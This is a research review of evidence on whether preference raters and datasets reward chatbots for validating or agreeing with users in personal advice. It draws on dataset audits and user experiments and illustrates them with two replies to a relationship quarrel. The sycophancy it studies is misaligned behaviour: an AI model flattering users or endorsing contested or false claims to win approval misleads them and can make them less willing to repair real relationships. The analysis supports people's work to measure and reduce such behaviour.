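Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained psychological strain biases raters toward immediate emotional acknowledgement and unconditional validation, most strongly for messages about distress, loneliness or loss. They have no data on this yet, and the best test would need records that only the companies have. They also worry that raters with the same employer and workload could develop the same bias, in which case checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal it.

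### Choosing differently the second time

Random error should show up when the same person judges the same replies twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots use what they remember about a user, participants chose which of two replies they would rather receive. Ten of them came back three days later and repeated some comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, we would expect this figure if each person picked their usual favourite four times out of five.

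Judgements that one reply was only slightly better were less consistent, so the researchers tested their models only on pairs where someone had found one reply much better. This inconsistency gives some support to OpenAI's and Anthropic's practice of discarding close comparisons, though the practice risks favouring comforting replies. The 68% is a rough estimate because it comes from ten people.

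Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether such ratings express preferences at all. They place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers people give because the task demands one, even though they have no opinion. Constructed preferences fall in between, and people form them on the spot from whatever stands out. These partly reflect what a person cares about, but they change with the context. Genuine preferences mostly survive a change of wording or a few weeks' delay. The researchers treat measurement artefacts, such as ratings from someone who misread the task, as a separate failure.

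A judgement about the text messages could easily be a constructed preference. On Monday a rater may think first of the woman's anxiety, and on Thursday the same rater may think first of the boyfriend's privacy. Both considerations are legitimate, and the rater may never have decided how to weigh them.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings where one person had rated the same or very similar material more than once. In their first dataset, PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. They found 44 cases where a person's scores for the same reply to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Judging by the content and the scores, they classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to PRISM's ratings as a whole. One person had rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello"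 at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

The second dataset was PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The researchers compared each person's ratings of prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. About 17% of these pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to one request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another.

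When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They write in the abstract that this filtering also moves mean ratings by over 13 points, but in the body of the paper, 13.19 points is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half of the raters and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points. Both results are about harm ratings, not comparisons of advice, so the numbers don't apply to replies like A and B.

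The more consistent raters gave higher harm ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Random error could produce a similar pattern. If careful raters give a dangerous prompt 80 out of 100, someone who picks numbers at random will average about 50 and look lenient, while someone who gives nearly everything 100 will look both strict and consistent. The result shows that unstable ratings can change a majority verdict, but it is weaker evidence that the instability reflects a real bias towards leniency.

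The researchers argue that inattention does not fully explain the inconsistencies, which persisted among people who passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits predicted hardly any of the inconsistency, so a company could not avoid the problem by recruiting a different group. The researchers mention time pressure as a cause of snap judgements but did not measure it.

A retest also misses errors that raters make consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The second rater would choose A every time and pass any consistency test. So would someone who always skims and always prefers the warmer opening. Filtering out inconsistent raters would therefore reduce guessing but could leave a bias towards kindness in place.

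### What happens when people have less time

Most experiments on time limits use tasks with a correct answer, and in those tasks less time does not always lead to worse work. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked online workers to judge whether a document was relevant to a search query. With time limits, the workers' judgements generally agreed more with those of professional assessors, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

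In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), people had 60 seconds to read arguments for different answers before choosing one. Several complained this was too short, so the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half of the next round's questions. Accuracy rose very slightly. People can evidently feel rushed without doing much worse, so there is reason to be cautious about the union's survey, in which workers reported on the accuracy of their own work.

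Raters do seem to need a minimum amount of time. *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020) found significantly worse labels from workers who spent less than 90 seconds on a task, and no difference in quality among those who spent longer. These workers set their own pace, so carelessness may have caused both the speed and the errors.

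None of these studies used personal advice, and no published experiment appears to have given raters different amounts of time to judge the same pairs of replies about a relationship. The most informative pairs would be ones where unhurried raters prefer the critical reply. If raters with less time split more evenly on those pairs, haste adds random error, but if most of them switch to the comforting reply, haste biases judgements towards comfort.

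Existing datasets can't easily replace such an experiment, even when they record how long each choice took. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank* that a fast choice often means a strong preference, so a rater who picks A in ten seconds may have skimmed or may have been sure from the start. Some people read faster than others, and some texts are harder, so they recommend comparing times only within similar groups, such as one rater's own choices. They tested their method on simulated response times, but for real comparisons of language model replies they used agreement between raters instead.

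Some psychological research indirectly supports the idea that hurried raters favour kindness. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) cites earlier research linking emotional and relational considerations to fast, intuitive thinking, and the weighing of consequences to slower reasoning. In the paper's own survey, people told to follow their immediate intuitions responded less to added information about consequences than to other changes in a moral dilemma. This fits the hypothesis, but the survey had no group told to think slowly. Intuition could also lead a rater to side with the boyfriend, if their first reaction is disgust at snooping.

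The clearest example of a directional error in real votes has a different cause, the way answers appear on screen. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, the French government's public site for comparing chatbots. When a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly either generated a new answer, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it, or showed a stored one all at once. The 265 texts shown both ways won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once.

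Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Visitors may give credit for work they can watch, or they may read text carefully as it appears but skim a finished block. If skimming is the reason, it counted against the answer shown all at once, whereas a hurried rater may skim both replies. Although the wording was identical, visitors called the instant version less complete and more often described it as superficial or incorrect, rather than attributing their choice to the display. The written reasons in *HelpSteer2-Preference* may also fail to identify what influenced the raters.

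## What preference datasets reward in personal advice

Raters may not know what influenced their choices, but a large enough set of those choices can reveal a pattern. Researchers audit a preference dataset by scoring both replies in each pair for some quality, such as how validating they are, and then checking whether the preferred replies score higher. A dataset can hold tens of thousands of pairs, so a language model usually does the scoring and people check a sample of the scores.

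The size of the effect depends on how the researchers treat ties. Suppose that in 40 of 100 pairs, both replies agree with the user to the same degree. In the other 60, raters prefer the more agreeable reply 35 times and the less agreeable one 25 times. The gap is 10 percentage points across all 100 pairs, but the more agreeable reply wins 58% of the pairs that differ. With 80 ties, the same 58% would give a gap of only about 3 points.

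The claim that preference data reward agreement comes largely from a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues, which *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) revisits. Sharma and colleagues used HH-RLHF, the public dataset of judgements from Anthropic's 2022 project on helpful and harmless replies. They had a language model label the replies with features such as assertiveness, then used a regression to estimate how well each feature predicted raters' choices with the others held constant. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But HH-RLHF is mostly about facts, and a reply that matches the user's views may simply be correct.

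### Advice questions in three datasets

Cheng and colleagues looked for a similar effect in personal advice. They used GPT-4o to pick out English questions about the user's own life, on subjects such as relationships, feelings and identity. This produced 946 questions from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback. These add up to 1,404, although the main text of the published paper gives 1,445. They then used GPT-4o to label whether each reply validated the user's emotions, used indirect language, and accepted the user's framing of the problem. They also scored 10,000 random pairs from HH-RLHF, half from its helpfulness data and half from its harmlessness data.

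In the table, the first figure in each cell is for preferred replies and the second is for rejected ones.

| Share of replies that | Advice questions | HH-RLHF, helpfulness | HH-RLHF, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validate the user's emotions | 38% / 33% | 4% / 4% | 6% / 4% |
| Use indirect language | 58% / 54% | 45% / 51% | 49% / 31% |
| Accept the user's framing | 18% / 19% | 79% / 60% | 31% / 49% |

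On advice questions, preferred replies were significantly more validating and more indirect, but no different in framing. In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues also scored indirect action, meaning advice limited to coping or reflection, such as telling someone to breathe when they should leave a toxic relationship. They found no difference in that measure either.

The framing figures for advice questions, 18% and 19%, are puzzlingly low given that elsewhere in the paper chatbots accept the user's framing in 88% of their replies to such questions. These figures may instead be the shares of replies that challenge the framing. Either way, preferred and rejected replies hardly differ on this measure.

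These results are weaker evidence about endorsement than they first seem. To detect validation, GPT-4o was instructed to check only whether a reply shows understanding of the user's feelings, and phrases like "I'm sorry to hear this" count. Reply B tells the woman that weeks of distance would worry anybody, so it would probably pass, as A would. B also words its advice as something she could do, which counts as indirect language. Liking validation and indirect language therefore gives a rater no reason to choose A over B.

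The framing measure comes closer to measuring endorsement, because B challenges the woman's assumption that her boyfriend's anger is the problem. Cheng and colleagues found no difference on that measure. Their results suggest that raters slightly favour sympathetic and gently worded advice, as might well someone who wants honest advice.

Human participants scored the replies in PRISM, while a language model scored those in UltraFeedback. For both datasets, Cheng and colleagues treated the highest-scoring reply to each question as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. They don't explain how they identified the preferred replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

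UltraFeedback supplies only 7% of the questions, so its difference in validation would have to be 71 points to produce the overall 5-point difference by itself. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, it would have to be about 20 points. PRISM's human raters are therefore probably responsible for a good part of the effect, though comparing the best reply with the worst probably makes it look larger than it would in randomly chosen pairs.

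Across all 10,000 HH-RLHF pairs, preferred and rejected replies accepted the user's framing equally often, about 55% of the time, but this average combines opposite preferences. In the helpfulness data, preferred replies accepted the framing 19 points more often than rejected ones, and in the harmlessness data 18 points less often. Cheng and colleagues suspect that many of the preferred replies in the harmlessness data are refusals. Most of these messages have nothing to do with personal advice, but the contrast suggests that raters' idea of a good reply can determine whether they favor replies that accept the user's framing.

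### Scoring agreement by whether the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, so their scoring must consider whether the user is right. Their grader is a language model with detailed instructions. It finds the claims in a user's message and labels each one as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or a matter of religion or values. It then rates the reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge (0) through neutral (3) to explicit validation (6).

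The woman's claim that her boyfriend's anger is unfair would probably count as contested, because reasonable people could disagree about it. Reply A would score 6, and Reply B would score 0 or 1 despite its sympathetic opening. This scale therefore separates the two replies, unlike the measure of emotional validation.

In a similar example of the team's own, a tenant plans to open multiple accounts to destroy a landlord's ratings after the landlord ignored black mould for six months and the tenant's daughter developed breathing problems. The researchers class one reply as a strong challenge, even though it says the tenant's anger makes sense, because it then distinguishes an honest warning from fake reviews. They class another as sycophantic because it sympathizes and then quietly goes along with the plan.

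The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user had made at least one claim, leaving 41,783 examples. The datasets were HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, for which people in five countries chose among four replies. The team split each four-way choice into three pairs, comparing the chosen reply with each of the others. The last column of the table leaves out ties.

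| Dataset | Pairs | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Preferred reply less agreeable | Gap | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52.5% |

HH-RLHF has a larger gap than Chatbot Arena only because fewer of its pairs tie on agreeableness. When one reply was more agreeable, raters in both datasets picked it almost 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, the chosen reply was the single most agreeable of the four in 5.3% of cases. Random choice would produce a rate of at most 25%, and less if several replies often tie for most agreeable, so the low figure does not necessarily show that raters disliked agreement.

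Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these gaps weak, but strong training pressure could make them matter. If two replies differed only in how agreeable they were, and a chatbot was initially equally likely to give either, training with β = 0.1 would make it give the preferred reply 97% of the time for a 58.8% preference and 73% of the time for a 52.5% preference. Real pairs differ in many other ways, so these figures are only illustrative.

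The grader is better at judging single replies than at comparing them. On 299 replies, its verdict on whether the reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged the reply and the human majority did not. When three language models judged which of two replies was more agreeable, any two of the models gave the same answer for only 54 to 61% of the pairs of replies.

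The gaps were still positive with all three models in every dataset, ranging from 7.1 to 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 to 10.2 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 in Community Alignment. The real gaps are probably larger if the models' errors are random. But if all three models tend to mislabel a friendly tone as agreement, the gaps partly measure a preference for friendliness, and adding more models would not reveal this error.

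### Undeserved agreement and undeserved criticism

The researchers also flagged replies that agreed with a claim that called for correction and replies that challenged the user without good reason. Most pairs had the same flag on both replies, so the overall differences are small. Pairs in which only one reply had a given fault show more clearly how raters chose.

| Dataset | Wins for the reply with undeserved agreement | Wins for the reply with undeserved criticism |
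|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 58% | 41% |
| Chatbot Arena | 55% | 26% |
| Community Alignment | 50% | 39% |

Replies with undeserved criticism lost more often than they won in every dataset, and in Chatbot Arena they lost about three times out of four. Replies with undeserved agreement won at least as often as they lost in every dataset. Even if raters don't particularly like flattery, training a chatbot on these choices would penalize undeserved criticism more than undeserved agreement. Agreeing would therefore be safer for the chatbot when it's unclear who is right, as in the quarrel over the text messages.

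### Moral and interpersonal claims

The figures so far mainly concern factual claims. About 92% of HH-RLHF examples and 86% of Chatbot Arena examples contain a factual claim, while only 13% and 18% contain a moral or interpersonal one. In Community Alignment, 30% of examples contain a moral or interpersonal claim. Such claims include users' moral judgements and their accounts of other people, so the category covers relationship quarrels but also moral opinions about strangers. None of the results is for relationship advice alone.

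The next table gives the gap for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
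| Unsupported, about the user's own character | too few | too few | −7.7 |

Contested moral claims most closely match the woman's question, and on these claims raters in all three datasets leaned towards the more agreeable reply. If half of these pairs tie, the more agreeable reply wins about 65% of the rest in HH-RLHF, 70% in Chatbot Arena and 53% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the best response to a contested claim is a balanced account of the different perspectives, so the first two figures are concerning.

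Invalid moral claims should be a better test, because a good reply would correct the user. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement more strongly on these claims than on any other kind in the table. Preferences in HH-RLHF also lean slightly towards agreement, while those in Community Alignment lean slightly against it.

These numbers are less certain than they look. For most kinds of claim, the paper reports only that each figure is based on more than 100 pairs. With 101 pairs, about half of them tied, the margin of error would be about 13 or 14 points either way, which would still leave Chatbot Arena's +23.4 clearly above zero.

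Distinguishing HH-RLHF's +3.4 from zero would take about 1,700 pairs, and only about 2,300 examples in the dataset contain any moral or interpersonal claim. It seems unlikely that so many of those examples contain invalid claims, particularly since HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena. Distinguishing Community Alignment's −2.3 from zero would take at least 3,600 of roughly 9,900 possible pairs. We should probably treat both as roughly zero.

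It is also unclear what makes a moral claim invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list as a limitation that the scoring "does not extend to advice, taste, or values questions" that have no reference answer. A language model labeled which moral claims in these datasets were invalid, and a voter who disagreed with a label may have picked the agreeable reply because it seemed correct.

The way the researchers grouped the examples adds to the difficulty. They appear to have labeled each example by its least valid claim, while allowing it to belong to several topics. If a user writes that vaccines cause autism and that his sister is a bad mother for vaccinating her son, the message would count as both invalid and moral, although its clearest error is about medicine. Some of the pairs behind the +23.4 may therefore reflect voters' views on false factual claims rather than on how people treat each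 other.

The grader also rated how open each user seemed to criticism. For contested claims across all topics, when the user seemed closed to criticism, the gap was about 19 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. At medium openness, it fell to 11.7 points in HH-RLHF and 6.0 in Chatbot Arena. When Chatbot Arena users had made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so if anything voters slightly favoured correction.

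On Chatbot Arena, users vote on the responses to their own messages, so not wanting criticism can affect how they vote. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters favour agreement partly because they share the user's belief. But Community Alignment shows the opposite pattern for contested claims, with a gap of 6.2 points for users who seemed closed to criticism and 11.6 points for those with medium openness.

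### Do raters reward flattery?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement. They note that the gap is often largest where agreement is appropriate. When a user says something true, the reply that confirms it is usually better, so a rater who picks it isn't rewarding flattery. Replies with undeserved criticism often lost, which supports this view. American raters in Community Alignment also leaned towards the less agreeable reply, by 14.2 points, when users made contested claims about themselves. That result comes from only 89 original choices, which the researchers split into 267 pairs.

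But raters in the three datasets did not consistently reject agreement when the user was wrong, which they would usually do if they rewarded it only when the user deserved it. In the American part of Community Alignment, the gap is larger for invalid factual claims (+10.1) than for valid ones (+3.4), though much of that difference is due to ties. Without ties, the more agreeable reply won about 60% of the time when the claim was false and 59% when it was true. These raters seem to have liked agreement about equally in both cases, though the figure for false claims comes from 125 choices.

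The charitable explanation is therefore stronger for facts than for morals. We know why an agreeable reply should win when a factual claim is valid, but nobody has shown that it should win when a moral claim is contested. Raters in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena nevertheless favoured agreeable replies to contested moral claims at least as much as to valid factual ones. The most useful comparison would be between valid and invalid moral claims in the same dataset, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for valid moral claims only for the American raters in Community Alignment, where the gap was −4.6 points, based on 36 choices.

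Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may have good reasons to prefer agreement, but a model trained on their choices may still learn to associate agreement itself with reward. Suppose a reward model learns from thousands of pairs in which the user was right and the confirming reply won. It could learn to check whether the user is right, or it could simply learn to score agreement highly. The second approach would often mispredict raters' choices in a dataset with many false factual claims, provided that raters preferred the corrections. It would do so less often on quarrels between partners, where there may be no correct answer and raters may favour agreement anyway. The researchers did not train any models on the raters' choices, so their audit cannot show which approach a model would learn.

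### Why the datasets cannot isolate a cause

Community Alignment's more varied raters may not explain its smaller gaps, because the three datasets also differ in their instructions, messages and competing replies. The workers behind HH-RLHF acted as the asker and looked for the more helpful reply. Visitors to Chatbot Arena brought their own questions, usually compared two different models, and received no guidance on what counts as better. Raters for Community Alignment compared four replies in a project on diverse values, which may have encouraged them to consider more than their own taste.

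More agreeable replies could win more often even if raters didn't prefer agreement, because better models might tend to write them. Suppose Chatbot Arena's voters care only about quality, and a strong model beats a weak one in 70% of votes. Suppose also that the strong model writes the more agreeable reply in 70% of the pairs that differ in agreeableness, and that agreeableness and votes are otherwise unrelated. The more agreeable reply then wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time, close to the 58.9% in the real data. If the better models were instead more willing to criticize users, their higher quality could hide a real preference for agreement.

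Language does not seem to explain Community Alignment's small gap, because the gap is also small in its English part, at +0.7. The mix of valid and invalid claims doesn't fully explain it either, because the gap for valid factual claims is still more than three times as large in the other two datasets. Part of that difference may come from Community Alignment's replies being very similar, not from its raters being less fond of agreement. Among its American raters, 80% of the pairs about valid facts were ties, but the more agreeable reply won 59% of the others, the same share as in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena overall.

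When more is at stake for the user, the gap widens in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but narrows in HH-RLHF, from 12.5 to 2.9. Workers who were playing a role may have been more cautious about serious matters, while real users with a serious problem may have wanted more support. The messages may instead have covered different topics, and the data fit either explanation.

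Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that the measured preference depends on the people, the examples and the task, but they suggest that representative rater pools may better capture preferences against inappropriate validation. They may be right, but their comparison cannot show that the pool is responsible. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, the dataset with the smallest gap, which is another reason to want a more direct test. In such a test, different pools would rate the same pairs of replies under the same instructions, and then a single pool would rate them under different instructions.

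## Experiments on whether raters like and notice validation

Experiments can separate agreement from a reply's other qualities better than an audit of existing data can, because experimenters prepare one reply that takes the user's side and one that does not, then randomly assign who reads which.

Researchers have used such experiments to test whether people rate endorsing advice higher and whether they notice the endorsement. One rater may notice that reply A takes the woman's side and like it for that reason, while another may find A more helpful without noticing this. Telling raters to mark down endorsement can only work if they recognise it.

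### Higher ratings for taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four posts from the forum AmITheAsshole, about conflicts over matters such as extended family or household responsibilities. The forum had blamed the poster in each case. Some participants read GPT-4o's reply, which took the poster's side, and others read a reply that agreed with the forum.

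In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers made the critical replies by having GPT-4o rewrite its own answers to follow the forum's arguments but keep the original style. The two versions therefore differed mainly in their verdict and the reasons for it. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied the tone, from machine-like to that of a close friend. In the other, with 801 people, the researchers varied whether they attributed the reply to a person or an AI.

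In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own, such as one over relationship boundaries or leaving somebody out, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the participant's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Participants then rated the advice and the chatbot. They also said how far they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the differences in average answers between people who got the endorsing version and people who got the critical one.

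| Average answer | Hypothetical conflict, tone varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the advice | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The other hypothetical experiment gave similar results. Participants believed 43% more strongly that they had been right and were 21% less willing to repair the conflict. Participants in the hypothetical experiments also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault after critical advice, compared with 50% after endorsing advice.

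These results matter for preference data because people can rate a reply higher even if it leaves the conflict worse. If the woman prefers reply A, the dataset records her preference, but not that she then felt less need to apologise to her boyfriend. The experiments measured intentions immediately after the advice, but nobody checked whether the participants' real relationships suffered.

In the live chats, the endorsing group's quality ratings were on average 0.46 points higher than the critical group's on a seven-point scale. Judging by the paper's confidence interval, individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A random participant from the endorsing group would therefore give a higher rating than a random participant from the critical group about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The more agreeable reply wins about as often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But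 each participant saw only one version, and people who compare two replies side by side may choose differently.

### Liking endorsement or disliking criticism

The critical chatbot in the live chats was much harsher than reply B. It was instructed to treat the participant's conduct as unjustified and morally unacceptable, even if the participant had done little wrong. Participants may have rated it lower as much because they disliked unfair criticism as because they liked being endorsed. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral version because participants often took replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval.

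*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that affirmed people's views with one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two. Those who used the affirming chatbot reported more emotional support than those who used the other, by 0.54 standard deviations, and more recognition of their strengths, by 0.73. They did not find it detectably better at providing practical advice or new perspectives.

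In another study, 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% picked the affirming chatbot, and neither of the others got more than a quarter of the choices. People who chose the affirming chatbot were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

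This choice is closer to a preference comparison than rating a single reply is. But the neutral chatbot also differed from reply B. Ibrahim and colleagues had a language model remove validating language from its answers, so it offered less sympathy as well as less agreement. The hypothetical experiments are still the best evidence about endorsement alone, because their critical reply kept the style of the endorsing one.

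People may also penalise criticism more reliably than they reward extra agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss public policy with a chatbot and another 198 use one for feedback on emails. Participants found the ordinary model more respectful and more satisfying than a version that prioritised accuracy over agreement. Versions instructed to be more sycophantic did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary model.

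The ordinary model was already quite agreeable, siding with users' stated views 72% of the time on one test, compared with 55% for the version that prioritised accuracy. With only about 50 people per version in each study, a small benefit from further flattery could have gone undetected. These topics are also less personal than a quarrel with a partner. Still, the pattern resembles the one in existing preference datasets, where raters penalise undeserved criticism more clearly than they reward undeserved agreement.

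The effect on repair also looks less certain when the comparison is neutral. In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more willing to apologise, rather than from the endorsing chatbot making them less willing. But blame and willingness to repair are different measures, so this result can't confirm that explanation.

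Which explanation is right may not matter much for preference data. If people rate critical advice lower even though it makes them more willing to repair a relationship, training on their ratings will discourage such advice in either case.

Higher ratings also accompanied a worse outcome in a study of repeated use. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people either to use one of the three chatbots for personal advice over three weeks or to a group without a chatbot. People with the affirming chatbot found their conversations more helpful than people with the neutral one did, but reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference in satisfaction was small, and they did not spend detectably less time with other people.

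### Can raters tell when a reply endorses?

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested whether lay raters notice endorsement in replies to people who are upset. They distinguish three behaviours:

- Soothe is comfort, such as treating feelings as understandable, calming the person or affirming their worth.
- Reframe is a different perspective, such as another explanation of events, some psychological background or gentle disagreement about who is to blame.
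- Endorse is agreement with the person's account of why something happened or who is at fault. It also includes language that intensifies their emotions.

Both replies to the woman soothe her, but reply A also endorses her view of the quarrel, while reply B reframes it.

The researchers collected 2,991 Reddit posts from forums for venting and seeking advice. GPT-5.6 answered each post three times, once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored the nearly 9,000 replies. Various forms of soothing appeared in 80 to 93% of replies, and various forms of endorsement in 19 to 40%. The correlation between soothing and endorsement was only 0.04, so a comforting reply was hardly more likely than any other to take the user's side.

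The next table shows how the friend and therapist replies differed from the ordinary ones, in standard deviations.

| Behaviour | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both the friend and therapist personas made the replies more comforting, but the friend persona agreed with users more and the therapist persona agreed with them less. The friend persona's added endorsement came mainly from agreeing with users about motives and blame rather than from more emotional language, so a rater who looks for gushing or angry replies could miss it.

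Chi and colleagues recruited 94 American adults online to find out what people notice. Each read one post and its three replies, without knowing that an AI had written the replies, and marked which behaviours each reply contained and how strongly. About three people rated each of the 90 replies. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies.

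In the following table, "caught" is the share of instances found by both clinically trained raters that a majority of lay raters also marked. "Correctly unmarked" is the share of instances where both trained raters found nothing and the lay majority agreed. The last two columns measure agreement, where 1 is perfect, but they use different statistics, so values are best compared within each column.

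| Behaviour | Caught | Correctly unmarked | Agreement between the trained raters | Reliability of one lay rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 86% | 59% | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Reframe | 67% | 80% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Endorse | 60% | 86% | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The lay majority caught only 18 of the 30 confirmed instances of endorsement, apparently because lay raters were more reluctant to mark a reply as endorsing than as comforting. They were about as good at telling endorsement from its absence as they were with comfort. If raters had marked at random, the first two columns would add up to 100% on average, but they add up to between 145% and 147% for every behaviour.

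If this is right, clearer instructions might help by telling raters how little agreement is enough to count as endorsement. But the evidence is limited, because with only 30 instances, the true share that lay raters catch could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The trained raters also disagreed fairly often about endorsement, so the 30 instances that both marked may be the more obvious ones, and lay raters might do worse on subtler cases.

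Individual raters were much less dependable than majorities, which is relevant to Chatbot Arena, where each vote comes from one person. A single lay rater's reliability for endorsement was 0.08, so it would take the average of about 12 lay raters to reach 0.5, compared with three for comfort.

### Similar ratings for different replies

The lay raters also scored how helpful each reply was, from 0 to 4. The ordinary replies averaged 2.73, the friend's 2.87 and the therapist's 2.78. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the friend and therapist as equally helpful if they differed by less than half a point, and the results met that standard. Desirability ratings did not differ significantly either, though the friend scored 2.93 and the therapist 2.67.

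The study shows that an average helpfulness rating can hide differences in how often replies take the user's side, but it doesn't show that raters are indifferent to endorsement. The friend and therapist replies differed by only about a third of a standard deviation in endorsement, and the therapist also offered more comfort and more new perspectives, which raters may have liked. The half-point margin is also generous, at an eighth of the scale. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the gap in quality between endorsing and critical advice was about a thirteenth of their scale.

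People notice sycophancy much more easily when it is blatant. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), participants read conversations in which a chatbot either agreed with and flattered a user or challenged the user's views. They rated the flattering chatbot 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic in one study of 291 people, and 1.57 in another of 295. These participants read whole conversations with strongly contrasting chatbots, whereas the lay raters in Chi and colleagues' study had to find endorsement in single replies that mostly sounded supportive.

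Rehani and colleagues also found that people react differently to different parts of sycophancy. Participants trusted a chatbot less if it seemed eager to please and more if it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation. Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust, to how good participants thought the information was, or to whether they would use the chatbot themselves.

These participants were observers, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants in the asker role rated endorsing advice higher. The contrast fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about shared belief. But the studies also used different chatbots, conversations and questions, so testing whether role explains the contrast would require an experiment that gives the same replies to askers and observers.

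Askers may also have more trouble noticing endorsement. In written comments that Cheng and colleagues collected, participants mentioned objectivity about as often for the endorsing chatbot as for the critical one. Some praised the endorsing chatbot as "fair" or unbiased. The woman could mistake reply A for a neutral opinion that happens to support her.

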